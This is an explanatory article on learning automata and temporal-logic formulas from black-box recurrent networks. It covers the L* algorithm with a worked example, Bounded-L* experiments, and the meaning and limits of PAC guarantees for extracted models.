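# Learning automata and temporal-logic formulas from black-box sequence models

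## What does it mean to describe a sequence model from the outside?

Automaton extraction techniques turn a neural network trained on sequences, such as the characters of an email address or the events in a log, into a small, explicit machine that behaves in nearly the same way. Most of the work deals with recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a vector of numbers, the state, from each step to the next. That vector can have hundreds or thousands of entries, and nobody can work out a rule by looking at it. Extraction produces a readable description instead, either a finite automaton, which is a diagram of a few states joined by arrows, or a formula of temporal logic, which is a one-line statement about the order in which symbols occur. Many of the techniques need only the network's outputs. The user feeds the network a sequence, records whether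 it accepts or rejects the sequence, and repeats.

Mayr (2019), in *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks*, gives the two main uses for such a description. It offers insight into why a network classifies a sequence as positive, and it allows formal verification, which means proving things about the automaton with existing tools for automata. Mayr also notes that the training data may no longer be available, in which case one can't learn the automaton directly from the data and has to query the network instead.

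### Words, languages and networks

In formal language theory, an alphabet is a finite set of symbols, such as {a, b, c}. A word is a finite sequence of symbols from the alphabet, so *cab* and *aaaa* are words, and so is the empty word, which has no symbols. A language is any set of words, with or without a grammar or a meaning. The running example will be the infinite language of all words over {a, b, c} that contain *ab* somewhere.

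An RNN acceptor is a recurrent network that ends in a yes-or-no decision. Ghosh and Neider (2020), in *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs*, define it by three things:

- a state, which is a vector of real numbers with a fixed starting value s₀, usually all zeros;
- an update function g, which takes the current state and the next symbol and returns a new state;
- a classifier f, which maps a state to 1 (accept) or 0 (reject).

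The network processes the word *cab* by computing s₁ = g(s₀, c), then s₂ = g(s₁, a), then s₃ = g(s₂, b), and it outputs f(s₃). The language of the network is the set of all words for which it outputs 1. This definition does not depend on how g works, so it covers both the simple networks of the 1990s and the later LSTM and GRU designs, which have more complex update functions.

Every acceptor has exactly one language, whatever its makers meant it to learn, and accuracy on training and test words does not establish which one. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, trained an LSTM network to recognise simple email addresses over 38 symbols (the lower-case letters, the digits, the at sign and the full stop). It scored 100% on both its 40,000 training words and 2,000 test words, but it also accepted *25.net*,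 which has no at sign, and *5x.nem*, which has neither an at sign nor a real ending. A GRU network that they trained on balanced parentheses also scored 100% on more than 44,000 training words, but accepted a word with unbalanced parentheses. Weiss and colleagues call such cases "annoyingly frequent".

This is less surprising given how few of the possible words were tested. Over 38 symbols there are about six quadrillion words of length ten, and the test set held only 2,000 words of all lengths. The same program generated the training and test words, by writing valid addresses and damaging some of them slightly. A perfect score is therefore good evidence of how the network handles the kind of word that program tends to write, but weak evidence of how it handles anything else. Testing on more data helps, but it can still miss errors. Weiss and colleagues cite an earlier network for writing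 out numbers, which made no errors on 2.2 million development examples but made a few on a fresh set of 240,000.

Mayr distinguishes two situations in which describing a network from the outside matters. Sometimes the intended language is known, as with email addresses, and the question is how well the network learned it. Often people have only examples and no definition of the intended language, and the question is what the network learned. A higher test score doesn't answer either question.

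### Automata

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has the same structure as an RNN acceptor, but with finitely many states. It consists of a set of states, an alphabet, a transition function that gives one next state for each state and symbol, a start state, and a set of accepting states. It reads a word symbol by symbol, changes state according to the transition function, and accepts the word if it ends in an accepting state. A language is regular if some DFA accepts all of its words and no others. The language of balanced parentheses with unlimited nesting is not regular, because a machine with a fixed number of states cannot count arbitrarily high.

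For the running example, three states are enough:

| State | on a | on b | on c | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start): no *ab* yet, last symbol was not a | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1: no *ab* yet, last symbol was a | 1 | 2 | 0 | no |
| 2: *ab* has occurred | 2 | 2 | 2 | yes |

On *cacab* the automaton starts in state 0 and passes through 0, 1, 0, 1 and 2, so it accepts. On *acb* it passes through 1, 0 and 0 and rejects, because the c between a and b returns it to state 0. The automaton never leaves the accepting state 2 once it gets there. Mayr's small example, the language of *ab* repeated any number of times, instead has a rejecting state from which no continuation leads to acceptance.

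A DFA for the running example needs at least three states. Two words can end in the same state only if both are accepted or both are rejected, and this stays true whenever the same continuation is added to each. The empty word and *a* are both rejected, but adding *b* to each gives *b*, which is rejected, and *ab*, which is accepted. The empty word and *a* therefore need different states, and *ab* needs a third because it is accepted and they are not. This test, whether any continuation distinguishes two words, defines "state" in automata theory, and much of the work on extraction relies on it.

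### Formulas

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes sequences by statements about their positions. Computer scientists first used it to specify concurrent programs and interpreted it over infinite sequences. Words are finite, so the relevant version here is the one De Giacomo and Vardi give in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. Ghosh and Neider adopt this version for networks.

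A word with n symbols has positions 1 to n. The formula a is true at a position if the symbol there is a. Formulas combine through the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and four temporal operators. A word satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 1.

| Operator | True at position i when | Example | Satisfied by | Not satisfied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X φ (next) | position i + 1 exists and φ is true there | X b | *ab* | *a* |
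| F φ (at some point) | φ is true at i or at some later position | F c | *abc* | *abab* |
| G φ (always) | φ is true at i and at every later position | G a | *aaa* | *aab* |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ is true at some position j, at i or later, and φ is true at every position from i up to but not including j | a U b | *aab* | *acb* |

Only X and U are basic. F φ abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ abbreviates ¬F¬φ: at no point does φ fail.

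Because X requires that position i + 1 exist, every formula that begins with X is false at the last position of a word, even "X true". At that position, ¬X b is therefore true and X ¬b is false. The formula G(a → X b), the natural rendering of "every a is immediately followed by b", rejects any word that ends in a. Allowing a final a requires an explicit exception, such as "or this is the last position", which is written ¬X true. In LTL over infinite sequences, GF c means that c recurs forever. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite word, GF c and FG c both mean only that the last symbol is c.

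The formula for the running example, F(a ∧ X b), is true when some a is immediately followed by b. On *cacab*, X b is true only at position 4, where the symbol is a, so a ∧ X b is true there and F makes the whole formula true at position 1. On *ba*, the formula is false, as it should be, because the only a is at the end and X b is false when there is no next position.

### How to decide, and what holds

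The transition table and the formula define the same language, but the automaton is a procedure, while the formula states the property itself. Anyone can follow the automaton to get a verdict on any word, using one look-up per symbol, but to learn that it tests for *ab* they have to trace paths and notice what the states have in common. (The descriptions beside the state numbers above were added to help the reader; an extraction algorithm returns only the numbers.) With the formula, the reader can see the property but has to work out how to check a word against it. Ghosh and Neider describe this as the difference between *how* a language is computed and *what* the language is, and De Giacomo and Vardi suggest that people avoid automata as specifications because they find them too procedural.

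Formulas are also easier to extend. We can add the requirement that c never occurs by writing F(a ∧ X b) ∧ G ¬c, and both conditions can be read directly from the formula. The automaton needs a fourth state, a dead end that every c leads to, and its table doesn't show the two requirements separately.

None of this proves that people understand formulas better. Ghosh and Neider use a formula's size, the number of its distinct sub-formulas, as a stand-in for how easy it is to understand. For example, F(a ∧ X b) has size five because its sub-formulas are a, b, X b, a ∧ X b, and the whole formula. They acknowledge that researchers do not agree on what makes a formula interpretable. A formula is also not always the shorter description. For example, a two-state automaton recognises the language of even-length words, which no LTL formula can define.

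### What the method sees, and how much it explains

A black-box method (called pedagogical in older papers) uses only the network's verdicts, while a white-box method (compositional) also reads the state vectors s₁, s₂ and so on. A black-box method works unchanged on any architecture, even one that its owner will not disclose. A white-box method has more information, since two words that leave the network in almost the same state will probably get the same verdicts when extended in the same way. *Formal Abstractions of Neural Sequence Models* (Weiss, 2021) compares one method of each kind, both built on L*, an algorithm that learns a DFA by making queries. It rates the white-box method faster and the black-box method simpler.

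Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers every word, so its language should equal the network's. A local explanation covers part of the input space, most often the surroundings of one input. Nearby inputs are easy to define for images, but what counts as a neighbour of a word depends on the application. LEXR, the method of Ghosh and Neider, therefore lets the user specify a region with an LTL formula and looks for another formula that describes the words in that region that the network accepts. Suppose a network accepts exactly the non-empty words made of a alone or of b alone. For the region F a, which contains the words with at least one a, the method should return G a. Local explanations can help because a network may behave quite differently in different parts of its input space, and one formula for all of them could be as hard to read as the network.

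### Cutting up the state space

The earliest extraction methods were white-box and global. Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, hypothesized that training gathers a network's states into clusters, one for each state of some DFA. They divided the range of each state entry into q equal intervals, which cuts the state space into cells. Starting from the cell of the initial state, they fed in each symbol and noted which cell the network moved to. They made every new cell a state of the automaton, then merged redundant states with a standard algorithm. They repeated this for several values of q and preferred the small automaton that turned up most often. In one test they recovered a randomly generated ten-state DFA without having looked at it beforehand. The trained networks misclassified a few of the 65,535 binary words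 of up to 15 symbols, usually under 1%, and the extracted automaton misclassified none. Watrous and Kuhn (1991), in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, demonstrated their own extraction method in the same period, and Christian Omlin and Lee Giles published the best-known version of the equal-interval technique in 1996.

Kolen disputed the premise in *Fool's Gold*. He built a network with three state units and started it from a thousand states inside a ball of radius 0.01. Within fifty steps, they had spread across the whole range the network could reach. However finely such a system's state space is divided, some cell will contain states with different futures, so the extracted machine's transitions will seem random even though the network is deterministic. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested this concern in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction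 from Recurrent Neural Networks*, using networks trained to recognise the Tomita grammars, seven small regular languages used as a standard benchmark. Random starting states made very little difference to the automata they extracted. The two results are compatible, since Kolen showed that a recurrent network can behave this way, and the later experiments showed that networks trained successfully on very simple languages mostly do not. Neither result is much evidence about large networks trained on messy data.

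Scale was a bigger problem, because dividing each of N state entries into q intervals produces q to the power N cells. Omlin and Giles worked with eight entries, which gives 256 cells at q = 2. In 2018, Weiss and colleagues ran the same technique on networks whose smallest state space had 2⁵⁰ cells, about a quadrillion. After 1,000 seconds it had not produced a complete automaton. The partial automata often had more than 60,000 states and covered almost no words of length 1,000. They were often over 99% accurate on the words they did cover, but possibly only because there were so many cells that each state the network visited fell in a different one.

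Clustering algorithms such as k-means avoid the explosion by grouping the states a network visits, but someone has to choose the number of clusters. Wang and colleagues explain that if the number is too low, two groups that should be separate merge, and the same symbol then seems to lead from the merged group to two different places. Weiss and colleagues tried k-means with up to 100 clusters. The automata extracted from the parentheses networks were roughly right to a nesting depth of three but also accepted some unbalanced words, and the automaton extracted from the email network rejected everything. Both techniques fix the cells before extraction begins and have no way to detect that they are too coarse, whereas a method that uses only the network's verdicts doesn't need cells.

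## How can an automaton be learned by asking yes-or-no questions?

A method that cannot see the state vectors has to work out an automaton's states from yes-or-no answers about words. The standard way to do this is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It learns the smallest DFA for an unknown regular language by making two kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a particular word is in the language. In an equivalence query, it presents a complete DFA, the conjecture, and asks whether it accepts exactly the words in the language. If it doesn't, the reply includes a counterexample, a word that the conjecture gets wrong. Researchers have improved L* many times since, and *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) describes all the major improvements as variations on it.

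Neither kind of query is enough in practice on its own. Membership queries alone can never identify the language, because infinitely many regular languages fit any finite set of answers, according to a University of Warsaw lecture on the algorithm. Equivalence queries alone could eventually identify it, since a learner can try every DFA in turn, but no polynomial-time algorithm can learn DFAs from them alone. Learning from a fixed set of labelled words is also hard, because finding the smallest DFA that fits the set is NP-complete. Mayr gives this as another reason to query a network instead of learning from its training data.

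### Suffixes that separate words

A suffix z separates two words u and v if exactly one of uz and vz is in the language. In the running example (the words that contain *ab*), the suffix *b* separates the empty word from *a*, because *ab* is in the language and *b* is not. Two words need different states if some suffix separates them, and they belong to the same class if none does. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, proved in 1957, a language is regular exactly when it has finitely many classes, and its smallest DFA then has one state for each class.

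A DFA needs at least one state per class, since words from different classes must lead to different states. One state per class is enough, because the classes themselves can serve as states. The class of the empty word is the start state, the symbol a leads from the class of u to the class of ua, and a class is accepting if its words are in the language. The transition on a doesn't depend on which word we pick from the class. If u and v are in the same class, then so are ua and va, because any suffix z that separated ua from va would give a suffix az that separated u from v.

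The language of balanced parentheses, which no DFA recognises, has infinitely many classes. Words made of different numbers of opening parentheses belong to different classes, because adding n closing parentheses balances only the word with n opening ones.

*Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) presents L* as an application of this theorem. Testing infinitely many suffixes is impossible, so L* starts with only the empty suffix. It treats two words as equivalent until some suffix separates them, and it adds suffixes only when the answers so far show they are needed.

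### The observation table

L* keeps the answers in an observation table, with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix. An entry is 1 if the prefix followed by the suffix is in the language, and 0 otherwise. The upper rows hold prefixes that may represent states. The lower rows hold those prefixes extended by one symbol, and L* uses them to determine where the transitions lead. If two rows have the same entries, no suffix in the table distinguishes their prefixes, so L* treats both prefixes as leading to the same state.

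The table has to meet two conditions before it can yield a DFA:

- It must be closed, which means that every lower row has the same entries as some upper row. Otherwise a transition would lead to a state that has no upper row. L* fixes this by moving the unmatched prefix to the upper part and adding its one-symbol extensions to the lower part.
- It must be consistent, which means that if two upper rows have the same entries, so do the rows for their extensions by any one symbol. Otherwise one state would have two different transitions on the same symbol. Suppose the rows for u and v match, but those for ua and va differ in the column for z. The suffix az then separates u from v, and L* adds it as a new column.

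Once the table meets both conditions, each distinct upper row becomes a state. The row of the empty word is the start state, and a state is accepting if its entry under the empty suffix is 1. The symbol a leads from the state for u to the state whose row matches the row for ua.

### A complete run

In the running example, L* begins with the empty word as its only upper prefix and only suffix. It then fills the table with four membership queries.

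| Part | Prefix | Empty suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | empty word | 0 |
| Lower | *a* | 0 |
| Lower | *b* | 0 |
| Lower | *c* | 0 |

All the rows match, so the table is closed and consistent. It gives a one-state DFA that rejects every word. L* submits this DFA as an equivalence query and receives the counterexample *ab*.

L* adds the counterexample *ab* and its prefixes to the upper rows, which are now the empty word, *a* and *ab*. It puts their extensions in the lower rows. With only the empty suffix, the rows for the empty word and *a* are both 0. But appending *b* to each gives *b*, whose row is 0, and *ab*, whose row is 1. The table is therefore inconsistent, so L* adds the suffix *b*.

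| Part | Prefix | Empty suffix | Suffix *b* | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | empty word | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper | *a* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Upper | *ab* | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Lower | *b* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower | *c* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower | *aa* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lower | *ac* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower | *aba* | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Lower | *abb* | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Lower | *abc* | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Every lower row now matches an upper row, and the three upper rows all differ, so the table is closed and consistent again. The rows (0,0), (0,1) and (1,1) become three states, of which only the last is accepting. The lower rows supply the transitions. For example, the row for *ac* is (0,0), so the symbol c leads from the state of *a* back to the start. The result is the same three-state automaton as before, and the second equivalence query confirms it. The whole run takes two equivalence queries and membership queries on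 17 different words. (The table has 20 entries, but *b*, *ab* and *abb* each appear twice.)

### One suffix is enough

Adding every prefix of a counterexample is wasteful when the counterexample is long. Rivest and Schapire showed in 1993 that a single suffix of the counterexample is enough to make progress, and that a binary search can find it (explained in Isberner and Steffen, 2014, *An Abstract Framework for Counterexample Analysis in Active Automata Learning*). The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* build the whole algorithm around this idea.

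The search follows the conjecture as it reads the counterexample. At any position, L* can replace the part already read with the prefix that represents the conjecture's current state, keep the rest of the word, and make a membership query on the result. At the start nothing is replaced, so the answer is the correct verdict on the counterexample. At the end only the prefix for the final state is left, and the answer is the conjecture's verdict, which is wrong. The answer must therefore change somewhere in between, and the suffix remaining at that point distinguishes two words that the conjecture treated as equivalent.

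In the running example, the one-state conjecture is still in the empty word's state after reading the *a* of *ab*. Replacing *a* with the empty word turns *ab*, which is in the language, into *b*, which isn't. The suffix *b* therefore separates *a* from the empty word, and L* can immediately add *a* as an upper row and *b* as a column. The prefix *ab* joins the upper rows next, because its row (1,1) differs from both existing upper rows. The final table is the same as before. Isberner and Steffen warn that the search is tricky to implement correctly.

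### How many queries L* needs

Let n be the number of states in the smallest DFA for the language. Two prefixes with different rows belong to different Myhill–Nerode classes, so the table has at most n distinct rows. Every counterexample leads to at least one new distinct row, so L* needs at most n equivalence queries.

The original version of L* needs at most on the order of kn²m membership queries. *Learning Automata with Name Allocation* (2025) cites Angluin's paper for this bound. Up to n counterexamples each add up to m prefixes, each prefix has k extensions, and the table has up to n columns. If L* adds only one suffix per counterexample, the table has at most n upper rows. For this version, the University of Oxford notes derive a bound of n²(k + 1) queries to fill the table plus n log₂ m to analyse the counterexamples.

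Suppose the smallest DFA has ten states, the alphabet has three symbols, and no counterexample is longer than 20 symbols. L* then needs at most ten equivalence queries, 400 membership queries to fill the table, and fewer than 50 to process the counterexamples. For the original version, kn²m is 6,000. If one knew that the DFA had at most ten states, one could instead query every word of up to 18 symbols, which is enough to tell any two such DFAs apart, but this would take about 581 million queries.

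The bound grows with the alphabet. With 38 symbols, as in the email network, the table for a ten-state DFA could take 3,900 queries instead of 400. In *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026) still name scaling as the primary challenge for this kind of learning, particularly with many input symbols. They study systems in which most symbols lead to an error that is visible in the output. A network's rejection of a word is less informative than such an error, because the network may still accept a longer word that begins with the rejected one.

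Later algorithms have improved on the original but not on the order of the Rivest–Schapire bound. L#, which Vaandrager and colleagues introduced in 2021, stores all the answers in a tree instead of an observation table and looks for proof that two points in the tree represent different states. Its bound is proportional to kn² + n log m, the same as for the best descendants of L*. Kruger, Garhewal and Vaandrager (2023), in *Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning*, proved that L# needs n − 1 equivalence queries in the worst case. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) lays the groundwork for checking such results with the proof assistant Agda, using L# as one of its examples.

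These bounds are on the number of queries, but Vaandrager and colleagues also count the symbols in them, because running time in practice depends on the total number of symbols. This matters for a recurrent network, which does one step of computation per symbol. The length m depends on where the counterexamples come from. According to the Oxford notes, the number of queries is polynomial in the size of the smallest DFA if every counterexample is as short as possible, but longer counterexamples make learning slower.

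### Putting a network in charge of the answers

In 2018, two groups applied L* to trained recurrent networks. Membership queries are easy because the network's output answers them, but equivalence queries are harder because there is no practical way to compare a network with a DFA on every word. In *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, Mayr and Yovine (2018) compare the network and the DFA on randomly drawn words and use any disagreement as a counterexample. Weiss and colleagues use the network's state to guide the search for counterexamples.

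However the counterexamples are found, L* has an advantage over dividing up the state space. As Weiss and colleagues point out, it separates two states only if the network has classified two specific words differently. A large automaton is therefore a sign that the network's behaviour is complicated, whereas a badly chosen grid can produce a large automaton from a simple network. L* can still wrongly merge words that an untried suffix would separate.

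There is also no guarantee that L* will finish. It always does if the language is regular, but recurrent networks can recognise languages that are not. In that case there are infinitely many classes, and every conjecture has a counterexample that leads to a larger one. Mayr and Yovine's algorithm, Bounded-L*, therefore takes two limits from the user, one on the number of states and one on the length of the words in membership queries. It works as follows:

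1. Fill the table with the network's verdicts and repair it until it is closed and consistent. If this requires a word over the length limit, stop and return the most recent conjecture.
2. Build a new conjecture and compare it with the network on a random sample of words. If they agree on all of them, return the conjecture.
3. If they disagree and the conjecture has more states than the limit allows, stop and return it anyway.
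4. Otherwise, add the counterexample to the table and go back to step 1.

The algorithm checks the number of states only after it has built a conjecture, so the automaton it returns can have more states than the limit allows. An automaton returned at either limit has also failed its last comparison with the network, though the number of disagreements gives some information about its error.

### The 2019 experiments

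Mayr tested Bounded-L* on five small LSTM networks in the 2019 thesis. The training words came from known automata, so Mayr could compare each network with the language it was meant to learn. In every example except the first, where the settings varied, Mayr aimed for an automaton that disagreed with the network on less than 5% of random words, with 95% confidence.

| Intended language | Network's error on test words | Limits | Automata learned |
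|---|---|---|---|
| Words over {a, b} that end in a, plus the empty word | none | none reached | the intended DFA in all 100 runs |
| A DFA from earlier work by Omlin and Giles | 43% | 10 states | 6 different DFAs with 11 to 13 states in 20 runs |
| The same DFA, with a second network | 33% | words of 12 symbols | 11 different DFAs with 4 to 27 states in 20 runs |
| The alternating bit protocol, a simple scheme for acknowledging messages | 25% | words of 5 symbols | 2 different DFAs, with 2 and 4 states |
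| Valid sequences of actions in an online shop | 0.006% | 10 states, words of 16 symbols | 6 different DFAs with 3 to 13 states |

The first network made no errors in testing on its language, so querying it was much like querying the intended DFA. Mayr notes that such perfect results are rare in practice.

The second network misclassified 43% of test words, and every run of Bounded-L* on it reached the limit on states. The automata it returned still disagreed with the network on less than 5% of random words. Extraction is supposed to describe what a network has learned, and these automata did that well, even though the network had learned its task badly. On the third network, every run reached the limit on word length, and all 11 automata missed the 5% target. This doesn't show that a limit on word length does more damage than a limit on states, because the two networks had different training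 data and may have learned languages of different complexity.

In the protocol example, every run that produced the two-state automaton reached the limit, while almost all runs that produced the four-state automaton finished normally. Every run used the same network and limit, so the difference must have come from the random words in the comparisons.

The online shop is the most realistic example. The network made only one mistake on 16,000 test words, an error rate of 0.0000625. Yet it accepted a sequence in which a customer opens a session, adds a product to the cart, empties the cart, looks at the available products twice and then buys the contents of the cart. Mayr concludes that the network had missed the rule that nobody can buy from an empty cart. Most of the extracted automata, including the one Mayr shows, rejected this sequence, as the rule requires, so someone who had read only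 the automaton would have thought that the network followed the rule. Mayr found the error only by comparing the automaton with the network.

Mayr calls the variation between runs a key concern. It may be partly because a network's language isn't regular, so no DFA is exactly right and different runs can produce different approximations. The random samples and the choice of counterexample also contribute. Bounded-L* used the shortest counterexample, and when Diego Zuluaga and Kevin Chacón tried other rules for choosing one, they found no evidence of an improvement. Someone who runs the algorithm only once could get a 4-state automaton when another run on the same network would have given one with 27 states.

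## What does a probably approximately correct guarantee promise?

Bounded-L* and LEXR both replace the equivalence query with a comparison on randomly drawn words. Angluin (1988) showed how many words to draw in *Queries and Concept Learning*. Angluin was thinking of human experts, who, like a network, can label a single case but can't reliably judge a whole rule. The resulting guarantee is called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) and meets a standard that Valiant (1984) introduced for machine learning in general in *A Theory of the Learnable*.

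### Error and confidence

The guarantee starts from a probability distribution D, a rule for drawing words at random. The error of a conjecture is the probability that the conjecture and the network disagree on a word drawn from D. Suppose the network accepts exactly the words containing *ab*, and the conjecture is "reject everything", the first one L* made in the running example. If D picks uniformly among the two-letter words over {a, b, c}, the error is 11%, because one of the nine words is *ab*. If D picks uniformly among the ten-letter words instead, the same conjecture has an error of 70%.

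The user sets two numbers between 0 and 1, ε and δ. A conjecture is approximately correct if its error is below ε. Because a random sample can be unrepresentative, the algorithm may still return a conjecture with an error of ε or more, but the probability of this must be at most δ.

Chen, Lii and colleagues (2015), in *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis*, compare this to inspecting a large shipment. A buyer who can't check every item picks some at random and accepts the shipment if they are all good. The buyer will occasionally accept a bad shipment by luck, but can make this as unlikely as desired by checking more items. (Chen and colleagues use δ for the confidence itself, so their 0.95 is 0.05 here.)

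### The size of each test

In round i, the algorithm compares its i-th conjecture with the network on r_i random words, where

r_i = ⌈(1/ε)(i·ln 2 − ln δ)⌉

Here ln is the natural logarithm and the brackets mean rounding up. The conjecture passes only if it agrees with the network on all r_i words. The guarantee follows in five steps:

1. Suppose the conjecture in round i is bad, meaning that its error is at least ε. A single random word then fails to reveal a disagreement with probability at most 1 − ε.
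2. The draws are independent, so all r_i words fail to reveal one with probability at most (1 − ε)^r_i.
3. Since 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε), this probability is at most e^(−ε·r_i).
4. The formula makes ε·r_i at least i·ln 2 − ln δ. Substituting this gives a probability of at most e^(−i·ln 2 + ln δ), which equals 2^(−i)·δ.
5. The algorithm can return a bad conjecture only if one passes in round 1, or in round 2, and so on. The probability of this is at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + …, which never exceeds δ.

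For ε = δ = 0.05, the test uses 74 words in round 1, 88 in round 2 and 199 in round 10. Ten full rounds use 1,366 words, which is very little work for a network. Ghosh and Neider report a case with these settings in which LEXR used about 1,400 random words before a formula passed. LEXR may have run more than ten rounds, because it can end a round as soon as it finds a counterexample.

The tests have to grow because every round gives a bad conjecture another chance to pass. A test of 60 words would be enough for a single round, but if the algorithm used 60 words every time and made ten conjectures in a row with an error of exactly 5%, the probability that at least one of them passed would be about 38%. With the growing tests it is about 4%, however many such conjectures there are. Each round needs only about 14 more words than the last to halve the bound on the chance of a mistake. If the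 user knew there would be at most ten rounds, 106 words in each would be enough. L* needs no more rounds than the smallest DFA has states, but nobody knows that number in advance.

Reducing ε requires many more words than reducing δ by the same factor. With both set to 0.05, round 1 requires 74 words. Reducing δ to 0.005 raises this to 120, while reducing ε to 0.005 instead raises it to 738. Even a δ of one in a million requires only 291 words if ε stays at 0.05. A user can therefore be almost certain that the error is below 5% with a few hundred words, but needs many more to bring it below 0.1%.

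### What the two numbers refer to

Each test must use new words, because a conjecture already fits the counterexamples that led to it. The membership queries that L* makes to fill its table don't count towards the guarantee, because L* chooses those words itself.

*Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, 2026) uses the same formula for test sizes with transformers. Da Silva and Yovine queried a transformer trained to recognise balanced parentheses and counted how many of the learner's queries on unbalanced sequences it accepted. It accepted 33 of 78 (42%) with one version of their learner and 9,535 of 12,001 (79%) with another. The network was the same, but the second learner used each acceptance to choose its next query. Each acceptance proves an error, but neither percentage estimates how often the network accepts unbalanced sequences in general.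 Da Silva and Yovine point out that estimating this would take a separate sample from a fixed distribution.

The confidence is also easy to misread, because it covers all runs, including those that never finish. With δ = 0.05, at most 5% of runs return a bad conjecture. If no DFA comes within 5% of a particular network, every conjecture is bad. The guarantee still holds, because at most 5% of runs end with a passed test, but every automaton those runs return is bad.

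Mayr adds that a test passed in round i gives a confidence of at least 1 − 2^(−i)·δ, which is 99.995% in round 10 with the settings above. This means that a bad conjecture would pass in round 10 less than once in 20,000 tries. Here too, the probability that a passing conjecture is good depends partly on how often the learner produces good ones. If the algorithm stops because it reaches a limit, only weaker bounds apply to the automaton it returns.

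### Approximately correct under which distribution?

There is no uniform distribution over all words, because there are infinitely many, so someone has to choose how long the random words should be. That choice can determine whether a description counts as approximately correct.

Suppose a network accepts exactly the words that contain an a, which is the language of the formula F a. If D draws eight-letter words uniformly over {a, b, c}, each letter differs from a with probability 2/3, so only (2/3)⁸, or 3.9%, of the words have no a. The share is smaller for longer words. The conjecture "accept everything" therefore has an error below 5%, and with a tolerance of 5% it counts as approximately correct for F a under the PAC definition, even though it also accepts every word with no a.

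The test may still reject it, since 74 eight-letter words will contain about three without an a. With longer words this becomes less likely:

| Length of the random words | Words without an a | Chance that "accept everything" passes the 74-word test |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19.8% | less than one in a million |
| 8 | 3.9% | 5% |
| 12 | 0.8% | 56% |
| 20 | 0.03% | 98% |

L* would avoid this mistake because it queries the empty word and *a* when filling its first table, and the answers differ. LEXR could still make it, since its learner receives only the counterexamples that the random tests find.

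Even the word "uniform" is ambiguous. One way to draw words of up to 20 letters is to choose a length from 0 to 20, each equally likely, and then choose the letters at random. About 14% of the words then have no a, so "accept everything" is far outside the 5% limit. Another way is to make every word of up to 20 letters equally likely. Nearly all of those words are long, so only 0.04% have no a, and "accept everything" is within the limit. Readers can't tell which method was used if a report gives only the phrase "uniformly random words of up to 20 letters".

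### Rare accepting words

L* can make the opposite mistake, returning "reject everything", whenever the network accepts very few of the words that D draws. For example, if a network accepts only the words that begin with *abcabc*, the smallest DFA for its language has eight states. As in the running example, L* first conjectures that the network rejects everything. Among uniformly drawn words of six or more letters, one in 729 begins with *abcabc*, so the conjecture has an error of 0.14%, and about 90% of runs would return it after the first test. The guarantee would hold in all these runs, but the user would have learned nothing about what the network accepts.

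Chen and colleagues run into the same problem with ordinary software. They learn automata that describe the paths a program can take, and the obvious way to sample those paths is to run the program on random inputs. But if a program takes a particular path only when two 64-bit integers are both zero, a random input triggers that path with probability 2^(−128), so no feasible number of random inputs is likely to reveal it.

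Angluin gives an example in which allowing a small error makes learning much easier. The unknown language consists of a single binary word of length n. Identifying it exactly by equivalence queries takes 2ⁿ − 1 queries in the worst case, which is over a million for n = 20. Under the PAC standard, the number of random words needed grows only in proportion to n. The learner returns the accepted word if it appears in the sample, and otherwise returns some other word that hasn't appeared. That other word is wrong, but any word with a substantial probability would almost certainly have appeared in the sample, so the right word and the wrong one are both rare enough for the error to be small.

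Rare words are a bigger problem for LEXR when the user asks about a region, because Ghosh and Neider measure the error over all words, not only those in the region. If 10% of the random words fall in the region, a formula can be wrong about almost half of them and still have an overall error below 5%. If fewer than 5% fall in it, the formula "false", which rejects everything, always has an error below 5%. The region G a contains only one of the 6,561 eight-letter words over a three-letter alphabet. In the experiments, LEXR nevertheless returned the correct formula, G a, for this region and a network trained on F a. Its random words must therefore have included some that contain only the letter a, which suggests that short words were fairly common.

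Valiant's original definition is stricter about rare accepting words. Its distribution covers only positive examples, the inputs that the target accepts, and the error is the share of these that the learned program misses. A program that rejects everything would therefore have an error of 100%. Where a learner may also accept wrongly, Valiant proposes a second distribution for the negative examples. One could likewise test a network's accepted and rejected words separately, with an error limit for each, but finding enough accepted words is difficult. Positive examples from the training data could help, if available, but they will mostly be words of the kind the network has already seen.

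### Choosing a distribution and reporting it

The proof works for any fixed distribution D, which is why Mayr calls the method "distribution-free". The user may choose any D and get a guarantee for it, but an automaton that passed under one D may not be approximately correct under another. Mayr drops D from the notation after defining the error, as do Ghosh and Neider, and neither paper states which distribution its experiments used, so their figures for ε and δ are hard to interpret. By contrast, da Silva and Yovine say that they sample uniformly over trees, which they use to represent nested sequences, with a maximum depth of five in the transformer experiment.

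The natural defence of the method is that users can choose a distribution that suits their purpose. In Valiant's account, the distribution reflects how often examples occur in nature. For a network in use, the equivalent is the distribution of inputs it receives. If a conjecture has an error of 0.001 under that distribution, its user will see a mistake about once in a thousand inputs, which is good enough for many purposes.

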